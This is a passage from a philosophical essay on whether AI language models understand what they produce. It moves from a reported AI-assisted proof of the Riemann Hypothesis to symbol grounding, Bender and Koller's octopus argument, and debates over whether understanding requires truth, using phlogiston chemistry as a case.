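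Levent Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement, issued a day later by the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, certifying both the proof and the statement it proves. They had run several independent checkers, written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

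Claude did not recall either result, because both were new. It may well have recalled all the ingredients. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis used many things that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The November proof struck him at first glance as completely different. But combining familiar ideas is not rote answering. The pupil who works out 7 × 13 by adding 70 and 21 is combining things she remembers, and her choice of what to combine is the best evidence that she can multiply. Montgomery's techniques had been in print for half a century and Bombieri's paper for a quarter of a century, but no number theorist had used them to reach 67.2%.

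A better objection is that Claude may have found its answers by trial and error. Someone who tries keys until a door opens need not know anything about locks, and a machine can likewise try proofs until a proof checker accepts one. Claude's 650 failures are consistent with this. But the arithmetic that rules out Block's table also rules out blind search. Nobody could try 10<sup>430</sup> strings of a hundred words, and these proofs are far longer than that. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that some 76,000 lines of the Riemann proof remained even after one team cut away the padding. Claude's guesses must have been far better than chance. It might have made them by seeing how the parts of the problem depended on one another, or by a highly trained sense of which moves tend to work in similar-looking arguments. Mathematicians rely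 on such a sense too, and it is not clear that having it is always different from seeing how the parts depend on one another.

The abilities Hills lists are better evidence of understanding than a correct proof alone. Claude wrote an explanation of how it had reached the August result, and its copies searched for counterexamples and found a second way to the same conclusion. The November method also worked in a changed case, proving a generalised hypothesis about a family of functions like the zeta function. On an ability-based account, this is strong evidence that Claude understood a good deal of number theory. Someone with a model-based account can treat it as evidence of what is inside the model, but Searle would not have been persuaded by any of it.

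The August result is the lesser of the two, but it is better evidence about Claude itself because nobody gave Claude mathematical ideas during the work. In November, Alpöge chose the direction, so he was part of the system that found the proof.

Someone can also have a correct proof without understanding it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge acknowledged in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof. Like Pritchard's boy after the fire, mathematicians for now know on excellent authority that the hypothesis is true, but do not see why. Lean's checker has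 checked every step, but hardly anyone would say that it understands prime numbers. Perhaps Claude understands the proof as a whole. But no single run of a model is likely to have had all 17 million lines available at once, so Claude may have understood each part as it worked on it without anything yet understanding the whole.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for a system that learns from text. The false distances in Feynman's textbook were consistent with one another, and the book contained no real measurements to contradict them. A proof can be checked from its text alone, because the theorem is established if each step follows from the axioms. A checker can therefore score proofs directly, millions of times, during reinforcement learning. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives this as the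 reason models have improved so much more in mathematics and programming than in writing or consulting.

AI performs much better on tasks whose success is easy to verify than on open-ended ones, and the gap may be growing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call it a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They had asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) reports similar findings from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

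It seems reasonable to treat success in mathematics as evidence of understanding mathematics and weak evidence of understanding anything else. Failures in other subjects do not show that a model's mathematics is only a skill that training built up wherever a checker was available. A number theorist who designs poor experiments and misjudges philosophical arguments still understands number theory, and competent people often have papers rejected. We usually assume that someone who can prove a hard theorem also has some judgement outside mathematics, because that person has spent decades dealing with other people and with physical objects. A model that has learned from text and a checker's verdicts lacks that experience, so its understanding of each subject has to be tested separately.

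## Whether relations among words can give them meaning

A computer can check a proof from its text alone, but most writing is about things outside the text, such as hamburgers, bears and surgical instruments. Searle's objection to the robot reply raised the problem of how a computer's symbols could be about such things. The psychologist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem, and in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) he illustrated it with a dictionary.

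Suppose someone has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. She looks up one character and finds others, then looks those up and finds more, without learning what any of them means. If she already speaks another language, the task is extremely hard but perhaps possible. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in roughly this way, drawing on their own language and their knowledge of what people write about. Harnad thinks she would have no chance if Chinese were to be her first language, and that a computer with only symbols and rules is in the same position.

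Some words can get their connection to the world through other words. Suppose a child has learnt from experience to recognise horses and stripes. If someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can identify the first zebra she meets. In Harnad's terms, "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, and "zebra" inherits its grounding from them. Dictionaries work for the same reason. As *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out, a reader who has learnt enough of the defining words by other means can learn the other words from their definitions.

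Harnad thought that to ground "horse" itself, the child needs two kinds of representation that are not symbols. One is a copy of the pattern that a horse produces on her senses, which lets her tell two horses apart. The other keeps only the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, which lets her identify an animal as a horse. He suggested that a neural network could learn those features from labeled examples. He was criticizing programs that handle symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle's argument also covers neural networks, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes. Harnad was also more hopeful than Searle. He proposed to test whether a system's symbols are grounded by seeing whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to, though he admitted that passing would not guarantee subjective meaning.

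A language model is a neural network, but one trained only on text cannot learn the word "horse" from actual horses. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) argues that ChatGPT lacks a direct connection, through senses and movement, between its words and the things they refer to.

### The octopus on the cable

A model's text contains far more than definitions. It includes recipes, quarrels and instruction manuals, and one might hope that enough of it would make up for the missing horses. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount would. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.)

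By form, these two linguists mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. By meaning, they mean a relation between form and something outside language, which is usually what the speaker wants to get across. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that somebody can use it to convey. To understand *e* is to work out *i*. When a guest says "Open the window!", the host understands if she realises that he wants her to open a particular window. Words also have a conventional meaning that stays the same from one occasion to the next, and this too connects language to something else, since one can test a sentence against the world. The argument then has three premises:

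1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an expression and something outside language.
2. Training on text supplies a language model only with form.
3. Nobody can learn how forms relate to something else from the forms alone.

So a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller support the third premise with an example from programming. They imagine a model that reads all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never sees a program run or its output, and is then asked to run one. They agree that this is unfair, and say that is their point, because the model has seen nothing that would tell it what the code does. Colleagues objected that real code often includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to recognise and interpret those tests would have some grounding as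 well as form.

Their best-known example is about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A says. He then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

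While A chats about her day, the octopus does well, because a reply to small talk only has to fit with what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he couldn't build it even if he had the materials. But B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about similar things, so the octopus says the same, which satisfies A. Finally, a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to explain how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say the octopus would give himself away at this point, if A survived long enough to notice.

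The octopus is supposed to fail in two ways. He cannot pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and his messages will sooner or later differ from those of somebody who can. The first failure is hard to dispute, but the second is a prediction about text, and it has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave A's question about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They have an advantage over the octopus, who overheard only two people, because their training text includes a great deal about bears.

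Bender and Koller foresaw the objection that there is an enormous amount of text to learn from. They answered that people keep forming new intentions, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But memorising replies is only one way of producing them, and Block's table is too large for any real chatbot to work that way. Current chatbots don't fully test the argument, though, because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and developers now also train chatbots on people's ratings and the results of running programs.

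In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They meant, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), that the models glue pieces of language together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The phrase is misleading if it suggests mere repetition. Models memorise some passages word for word, but *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that they also demonstrably produce text that is not in their training data. The phrase's serious claim is about meaning, and researchers disagree about it. In a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

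### Meaning as a place among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny the first premise. They defend conceptual role theory, on which a word gets its meaning largely from its relations to other words and concepts. "Justice" has a meaning although nobody can point to justice, and so does "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought they referred to two different things, so the names must differ in meaning even though they share a referent.

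The theory also covers ordinary objects. Most people who hear "postage stamp" picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps out of clear glass, track them entirely online, or print some larger than a house for very large parcels. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. If so, anyone who knows how stamps are related to payment, letters and delivery knows most of what "stamp" means, and the text contains all of those relations.

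It is there because the people who wrote the text had the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare a language model to an astronomer who works out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which she can do because gravity produced them. If that comparison is fair, it also counts against the third premise, since the astronomer learns about something that is not in her data. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) make a similar point about grammar in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, where they say that a system trained on strings of words need not be limited to representing strings, any more than people who learn a language from sounds can represent only sounds. Bender and Koller could reply that children hear those sounds while other people are looking at things and handing them over. They note that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it.

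Experiments described by van Duijn and colleagues suggest that text contains a good deal of this structure. In one, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, another early language model, a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid world written out as text. GPT-3 could then use direction words that were not in the examples. It could still do so after the researchers rotated the grid world, but not after they scrambled which word went with which direction. So GPT-3 seems to have already learnt how directions relate to one another, and to have needed only a few examples to fit them to the grid. Harnad's codebreakers do something similar when they recognise a few names in an unknown script. However, the grid was made of text, so the experiment does not show that GPT-3 could identify directions in the physical world.

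Relations among words also don't settle what the words refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have written the same sentences about "water", yet the word referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. They also concede that the octopus lacks other parts of that role, such as knowledge of what a coconut looks like.

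Block's early version of conceptual role theory poses a more awkward problem. Millière and Buckner point out that his roles ran from the senses to behaviour, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense. They also doubt whether a statistical association between words amounts to an inference. A model might learn that "stamp" often appears near "letter" without being able to conclude anything from it. Changing the question can test this, as it did with the times table. If a model can predict what will happen to a letter whose stamp falls off in the rain, it has more than an association between two words.

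### Meaning as an inheritance

Reference is the part of meaning that conceptual role theory explains least, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) start with it in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* In their example, Luke is taking a logic class and has only ever read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He texts the claim to a friend, but Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved it. If a word referred to whatever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But his message is about Peano, and it is false. By contrast, if ants crawling through sand happened to trace the same sentence, they would not have said anything about anyone.

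The difference between Luke and the ants is that Luke's word has a history. He got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Similarly, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, because her community uses "beech" for beeches and includes experts who can tell the two apart. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore deny the second premise. The text a model learns from is more than form, because each word in it has a history that connects it to the world. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke, and his word still refers to Peano.

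They do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer, since this may depend on whether the model belongs to the community that uses those words. Some philosophers think that a speaker must at least intend to use a name as others do, and doubt that a model intends anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, think that the words can refer even if the model intends nothing, as the words on a photocopy do. But language models, unlike photocopiers, can also invent names for things they have just made, such as parts of a picture drawn with keyboard characters. Lederman and Mahowald are willing to account for this by crediting models with beliefs and intentions, if that best explains the models' behaviour.

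Mandelkern and Linzen's last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns English from a screen connected to his brain. When he writes "Get me out of here!", most people would agree that he is talking about the chamber. They may agree partly because they know that Izzy is human and has a body that could be let out.

Referring to something in this way also requires much less than understanding it. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, but he still could not find one. Similarly, Luke can refer to Peano but knows nothing true about him. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they are not asking Bender and Koller's question, which is whether a system can learn the relation between words and things. They ask whether the system's words stand in that relation, and a model's words could do so without the model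 having learnt what they refer to.

### Making up for missing context

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, the philosopher Christoph Durt accepts Bender and Koller's conclusion but gives a better account of why the models do so well. He distinguishes context, which includes the whole situation in which people use words, from co-text, which is only the surrounding text and is all a language model has. A child who learns the word "cat" also has context, because she already knows the furry animal and knows that somebody is talking to her about it.

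Durt discusses an example from the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. The word then has some meaning for her, because she can connect it with India, reeds and music. Manning concludes that models learn meanings from such connections too. Durt replies that the description helps her only because she already understands "oboe" and "India". If she understood no words at all, she would be like someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary.

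But people wrote the co-text in real situations, so its patterns are tied to those situations. Durt thinks a model can make up for much of the context it lacks by recombining these patterns, especially when a person interprets the result. He therefore rejects an assumption that the octopus story adds to the three premises, that a system's writing will soon show if it lacks meaning. If a model could make up for all the missing context, Durt would need to explain what it still lacked. On an ability-based account of understanding, it would lack nothing. Durt would have to say that understanding also requires taking part in the life that the words belong to, as a model-based or historical account might.

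Brain research gives some support to a position between the extremes. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue that the brain's language areas alone provide only a shallow understanding, built from patterns in how people talk. These areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog, and people with severe damage to them can still reason and know about the world. Casto and colleagues propose that deep understanding requires the language areas to pass information to other parts of the brain that deal with objects, places, other minds, perception and movement. They compare the language areas to early text-only models such as GPT-2. If they are right, relations among words are part of human understanding but far from all of it. A network would not necessarily need a camera to get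 the rest, since it might build some of it from text, such as an internal sense of which sentences are plausible.

### One word in three systems

The word "scalpel" shows where these views differ. A model that has learnt only from text can say that a scalpel is a small, very sharp knife for surgery, and explain why a surgeon would not use scissors for the first cut. It can also explain why a laser scalpel counts as a scalpel although it has no blade. Conceptual role theorists would say that the model has most of the word's meaning. On the causal-chain view, the model's word may refer to scalpels because its use traces back to the surgeons and instrument makers who used it first. Durt would say that the model's answers are useful to a surgeon because she supplies the context. Harnad, and Bender and Koller, would say that the model is still only relating words to other words, and could not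 choose the scalpel from a tray.

A model trained on images as well as text might be able to recognise a horse, at least in a photograph. It has learnt from pictures paired with words, much as Harnad's network was supposed to learn from sensory patterns paired with names. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad argues that such training only replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image dictionary, since the model receives the images as statistical codes. But the brain also receives coded input, as signals from the eyes, so if coding were enough to prevent grounding, people would have the same problem. A better reason for caution is that other people took the pictures and the model has never handled what they show.

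A model may also answer questions about a picture without using it. *SurgCheck* (2026) asked models questions about images of surgery, then reworded the questions to remove hints about the answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, fell from 28.1% to 24.6%, a loss of about an eighth of its correct answers. EndoChat, a model specialised for surgery, fell from 18.2% to 16.4%. Both models did badly even with the hints, and larger ones might do better. But a model that says "scalpel" because of how the question is phrased is answering by rote, and the image has not grounded its answer.

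The third system controls a robot. *RoboNurse-VLA* (2024) describes a robotic scrub nurse that grasps surgical instruments and hands them over. It combines the language model Llama 2 with a program that picks out objects in an image. If a robot like this responds to "scalpel" by handing over scissors, the mistake is no longer only verbal, because the surgeon is holding the wrong instrument. When it succeeds reliably with new trays and unfamiliar scalpels, it passes the part of Harnad's test that concerns identifying things. Durt would still object, because he thinks sensors and motors would only give a language model more co-text. His objection is close to Searle's argument about the man inside the robot and has the same weakness, since it assumes that what a part receives as mere data cannot mean anything to the whole.

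The second premise, that training supplies only form, does not hold for a system that also perceives and acts. Bender and Koller agree that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text together with other data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. Robots and image models therefore do not refute their argument, which still applies to models trained only on text.

Some software no longer fully fits the premise, even though it has no body. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes a file and then finds that it can't open it, which gives it feedback on its use of the words "delete" and "file". They add that this feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and changes the model permanently only if developers use it for further training. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the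 words. Deleting files also won't teach an agent much about words for physical objects, such as "scalpel".

Grounding a word does not give a system understanding of the subject either. A robot could learn to hand over scalpels perfectly without knowing why surgeons want them, while a text-only model could explain the choice of blade but be unable to find one. Both lack something a competent nurse has. Which of them understands scalpels better depends on what "understands" means, as it does for the two programs that predict falling objects.

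Whether words mean anything to a system is also a different question from whether what it has learnt is true. Luke's message could not have been false if it had meant nothing. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what speakers intend with the facts, because speakers can be mistaken or lie. A surgeon in 1850 had handled scalpels for his whole career, so the word meant something to him on any of these theories, but like most of his colleagues he saw no need to sterilise the blade between patients. A text-only model will correctly write that an unsterilised blade can spread infection, even if Harnad is right that "scalpel" means nothing to it.

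## Understanding that rests on false premises

The surgeon of 1850 was wrong about infection, although his words had meaning and his beliefs may well have fitted together. Eighteenth-century chemistry is a better-documented case. Most chemists then explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that the German physician and chemist Georg Ernst Stahl believed was present in everything that burns. Phlogiston does not exist, but for decades the theory gave able people connected answers to most of their questions about fire and metals.

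### Phlogiston from the inside

Stahl's followers held that a burning candle gives off phlogiston, which the surrounding air absorbs. They thought air could hold only a limited amount, so a candle under a jar goes out once the air inside is saturated. A chemist who understood this could correctly predict that a fresh candle would go out at once in the same air. Breathing seemed to give off phlogiston too, so the chemist could also correctly predict that a mouse would not survive long there. A sprig of mint left in the jar for some days makes the air fit for candles again. The chemist could conclude that plants absorb phlogiston, which would also explain why wood burns. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned far more brightly than in ordinary air. He called it dephlogisticated air because, in theory, air without any phlogiston could absorb the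 most.

The phlogiston theory also covered metals. Many metals, when heated strongly in air, turn into a powder that chemists then called a calx and now call an oxide. Stahl's followers thought that the metal had lost its phlogiston, so a metal was a calx plus phlogiston. They took charcoal to be very rich in phlogiston because it burns away almost completely. Many ores are calxes, so on this theory, heating ore with charcoal moved phlogiston from the charcoal into the calx and produced metal. The phlogiston in all metals even explained why metals, which are mostly shiny and easy to hammer into shape, resemble one another more than their ores do.

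The theory could also guide experiments. Some metals give off hydrogen, then called "inflammable air", when they dissolve in acid. Their calxes dissolve without giving any off, as expected if a calx has no phlogiston left to lose. If inflammable air is rich in phlogiston, heating a calx in it should produce metal. Priestley tried this with the calx of lead, and found that the gas disappeared and lead formed.

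Phlogiston chemists did much more than repeat memorized answers. They could explain the facts in their own words and apply the explanation to new cases, and both abilities are on Hills's list. Chang points out in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that the theory had detailed links to observations and practical work, so it is a misconception that phlogiston was purely imaginary.

The phlogiston theory had trouble explaining why a metal becomes heavier when it turns into a calx, although it is supposed to be losing phlogiston. A few people suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan more sensibly accepted that the metal absorbs something from the air while its phlogiston escapes. He thought that the calx then contained either water or fixed air (carbon dioxide), depending on the temperature. But experimenters could extract no fixed air from a calx, at any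 temperature, unless it contained carbon as an impurity. Kirwan's explanations became so tangled that he gave up phlogiston.

Henry Cavendish did better. In 1784 he proposed that dephlogisticated air is simply water without its phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist who named this gas oxygen, held that a metal gains weight by combining with it. Cavendish could reply that this comes to the same thing as losing phlogiston and gaining water. If φ stands for phlogiston, then

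metal + (water − φ) = (metal − φ) + water.

The left side is Lavoisier's account in Cavendish's terms, and the right side is Cavendish's own. The calx has the same weight in both, and Cavendish thought it would be very hard to decide between them by experiment.

Lavoisier's chemistry also contained falsehoods. He thought that the heat of a fire came from caloric, a fluid that oxygen gas contained and released as it condensed. But gunpowder burns without oxygen gas, and burning charcoal gives off heat even though it produces a gas. He also thought that every acid contained oxygen. His table of elements included a "muriatic radical", which he expected to obtain one day by removing the oxygen from hydrochloric acid, though that acid contains none. Chang finds it difficult to say which theory fitted the known facts better. Lavoisier was still right about the main point, that oxygen is real and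 combines with whatever burns in air, but chemists in the 1780s could not have discovered this by asking which theory was more coherent.

*Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that the phlogiston theory succeeded partly because it got some of the world's causal structure right. When chemists thought a substance was losing phlogiston, it was usually gaining oxygen, and vice versa.

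| What happens | Explanation with phlogiston | Explanation with oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| A candle dies in a closed jar | The air can take up no more phlogiston | The air has too little oxygen left |
| A plant makes the air fit for candles again | The plant absorbs phlogiston | The plant gives off oxygen |
| Charcoal turns a calx into metal | Phlogiston passes from the charcoal to the calx | Oxygen passes from the calx to the charcoal |
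| A metal becomes heavier as it turns into a calx | The metal loses phlogiston, so something else must enter it | The metal takes up oxygen |

Oxygen has weight, so a substance exactly opposite to it would need negative weight. Phlogiston theory could therefore deal with candles and charcoal but ran into difficulty when people weighed a calx.

### Exchanging the names

A complete exchange of names would have no such weak point. Suppose someone takes everything that people have ever written and exchanges "oxygen" and "nitrogen" throughout, along with the chemical symbols and related words such as "oxygenate". According to the new text, nitrogen makes up about a fifth of the air and candles go out without it. The general argument then has three premises:

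1. Exchanging names one for one preserves every relation among the items in a body of text.
2. A learner that receives only those relations does equally well on either version.
3. The two versions contradict each other, so at most one of them describes the world.

So a learner's success with its data cannot show that what it has learnt describes the world.

For a language model, one can check the first two premises exactly. The network receives the word "oxygen" as an arbitrary number, say 4,017, to which the engineers have attached a list of random starting values. Suppose the number for "nitrogen" is 9,260. If the engineers swap the two numbers everywhere in the training data, and also swap the two lists, every later calculation comes out the same, with the same penalty −log *p* at every step. Training ends with the same network, except that the two numbers have changed places.

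One objection to the third premise is that the new text is not false, because it is written in a slightly different language. If people had always called oxygen "nitrogen", then "candles need nitrogen" would be true. The objection is fair, because relations among words do not determine what the words refer to, as Putnam's story of Twin Earth showed. But if a nurse asks such a model what to give a breathless patient, it answers "nitrogen", and she fetches the cylinder with that label. Nothing in the model's data could have shown that this was the wrong gas, whether the model has a false belief about nitrogen or a true one in a different dialect.

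Epistemologists have long argued about a similar problem with coherence theories of justification, which hold that a person is justified in a belief if it belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another. According to the isolation objection, such a system might have no contact with the world. For example, a novelist could write the history of an invented country in which all the events fit together. On a coherence theory, someone who believed every word would be as justified as a real historian.

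Laurence BonJour replied in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that the system must also take in observations. He meant beliefs that occur to a person without choice or inference, as when she looks up and finds herself believing that there is a red book on the desk. She must treat many such beliefs as reliable and be ready to revise the rest of her system when they conflict with it. New observations would soon conflict with a made-up system, and would keep doing so. BonJour argued that if a system stays coherent for a long time while taking in observations, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world that causes them.

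This is a good answer to the novelist, but critics doubted that a coherence theory could use it, since a person can rely only on other beliefs to tell which of her beliefs are observations. BonJour later abandoned the theory. A language model in training does have something like his observations, because the training text determines the next token, which often contradicts the model's prediction. This keeps the model from settling on a consistent story unrelated to the text. But if someone has swapped the names in that text, each new sentence will confirm the swap.

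### Whether falsehoods cohere as easily as truths

The exchange of names supports the view that nothing in the relations among data marks the data as true. But a false body of data is probably less likely to cohere than a true one, because truths never contradict one another and people who make mistakes independently tend to make different mistakes.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis illustrated this with witnesses who separately tell the same story. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, only one of them right, and each witness gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Two witnesses will both be right 25% of the time. They will agree on a wrong answer only about 0.25% of the time, because the second must pick the same one of the 99 wrong answers as the first. If they agree, the odds are 99 to 1 that they are right. If a third witness agrees, the odds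 rise to 9,801 to 1.

These odds depend on the witnesses being independent. If the second only copies the first, their agreement is no better evidence than the first witness's word alone. Agreement can greatly strengthen weak evidence, but each witness must have some connection with the facts. If both picked from the 100 answers at random, the chance that they were right would still be 1 in 100 when they agreed.

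Independent evidence often exposes a consistent error. In *Thank You for Misunderstanding!*, Rice and Khalifa describe how Lord Kelvin argued from the cooling of the earth that it was between 20 and 100 million years old, while Darwin thought that evolution needed hundreds of millions of years. Scientists who tried to resolve the conflict found that Kelvin had left out the heat from radioactivity. Kelvin had also assumed that the earth was rigid and uniform, and one of his assistants, John Perry, showed that if it was not, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. Kirwan's difficulties with fixed air also arose from results that nobody had produced to suit his theory.

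Errors with a common source are much harder to catch than independent ones. The distances in Feynman's Brazilian textbook agreed with one another, presumably because somebody had calculated them all from the same formula. A clock that runs slow makes every measurement wrong by the same proportion. The extreme case is swapping two names everywhere they appear. What a learner can get from a large body of text depends on whether its mistakes are independent or copied. Researchers have begun to test this by training models on false data.

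### Whether understanding requires truth

A phlogiston chemist might explain, fluently and in detail, why a candle went out. If understanding is factive, meaning that it requires truth as knowledge does, he doesn't understand why it went out. Most philosophers think that understanding why something happened is obviously factive. In an example of Pritchard's, someone believes that an arsonist burned down his house, when the real cause was faulty wiring. However well his story fits together, he doesn't understand why the house burned down. In an example of Grimm's, someone finds the refrigerator warm and unplugged, and thinks he understands why it stopped working. In fact it had short-circuited, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire.

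One of the few dissenters, Baker, holds that understanding why something happened takes only knowing what happened and making reasonable sense of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection involving a self-proclaimed psychic who sees a stranger trip and believes he caused it. His friends and family have given him reason to trust his powers, because they find it kinder or safer to humour him. The fall makes sense to him, but he is far from understanding why it happened. Baker could answer that his belief isn't reasonable, but she would then need an account of reasonableness that counts the phlogiston chemist as reasonable but not the psychic.

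Understanding a whole subject is harder to judge, because no expert has only true beliefs. Kvanvig therefore allows false beliefs about peripheral matters but not about central ones. On this view, a historian who has the wrong date for a minor skirmish can still understand the war, but a chemist who believes in phlogiston does not understand combustion. This matches many everyday judgments. But nobody has said exactly what makes a belief central, and it seems harsh to deny that someone understands a subject because of one false central belief, however much else they have got right.

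Elgin argues in *Understanding and the Facts* (2007) that someone can understand a subject even if one of their central beliefs about it is false. A child in second grade believes that human beings descended from apes, when strictly humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. The child still has some grasp of evolution, and certainly a better one than a classmate who thinks that humans did not evolve. Copernicus falsely believed that the earth goes round the sun in a circle, but he understood the planets better than the astronomers who put the earth at the centre. Elgin thinks that a theory of understanding that rules this out is of little use for science, which has not yet reached the final truth about the planets either.

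The best reply to Elgin is that the child's understanding comes from other things she believes. Ross, in *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (2021), points out that a child who learns that humans descended from apes also learns that they have non-human ancestors and that they changed gradually over time, both of which are true. A child who thinks the change happened overnight understands less, although she believes the same falsehood. If two children share these true beliefs and only one is then told that humans descended from apes, Ross sees no reason to say that her understanding has improved unless she infers something else that is true. He accepts that the falsehood may help her reach truths later, but holds that only the truths count as understanding. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* reads Elgin's own view similarly, treating the falsehoods as instruments.

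The phlogiston chemist had truths of this kind too. He saw that burning, breathing and the making of a calx are processes of one sort, and that smelting reverses them. But he connected these truths through the idea of phlogiston, and without it he would have had no reason to expect inflammable air to turn a calx into metal. If understanding consists in grasping connections, as Kvanvig and Grimm both think, removing the falsehood may not leave the chemist's understanding intact. Ross can say that the chemist grasped a true pattern under a false description. That seems about right, but Ross would then be conceding that the false description contributed to his understanding.

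Linda Zagzebski goes further and holds that a falsehood can sometimes be better for understanding than the truth. For example, people learn that the speed of an object falling in a vacuum increases by 32 feet per second every second. This ignores the gravity of everything except the earth, but the full truth is so complicated that most people would understand less if they tried to take it in. For Zagzebski, understanding depends mainly on internal consistency and on being directly aware of the connections one grasps. Critics object that two people could then understand a subject equally well even if each denied everything the other believed. It is also unclear why a student who gets a bad grade would say "I thought I understood this" if understanding required only consistency.

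Physics supplies the hardest cases for those who think that understanding requires truth. *Non-Factive Understanding*, by Doyle, Egan and colleagues, defends the opposing view that at least one false claim provides understanding that would not improve if the claim were dropped or replaced with a more accurate one. Their example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *NkT*, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, number of particles and temperature. Physicists derive it by assuming that the particles do not interact. This is false, and a gas whose particles did not interact could never settle at a definite temperature. But including the interactions replaces one simple factor in the derivation with an enormous sum over the positions of all the particles, which obscures why the law holds. By treating liquid helium as a gas of non-interacting particles, physicists can even predict that it will become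 a superfluid, which flows without friction, although the predicted temperature is 3.3 degrees above absolute zero and the actual one is 2.17.

The gas law assumes that particles don't interact, but physicists know that they do. Pritchard suggests that physicists accept the assumption for a purpose without believing it, and Strevens thinks that it correctly shows which factors make no difference to the law. Priestley, by contrast, believed in phlogiston. Rice and Khalifa say that someone misunderstands an event if their central beliefs about why it happened are false, which differs from both deliberately using a falsehood and having no idea. By that standard, Priestley misunderstood combustion, while a cook who had never wondered about it merely lacked understanding. The gas law therefore gives little support to the claim that Priestley understood combustion, even if Doyle and colleagues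 are right about physics.

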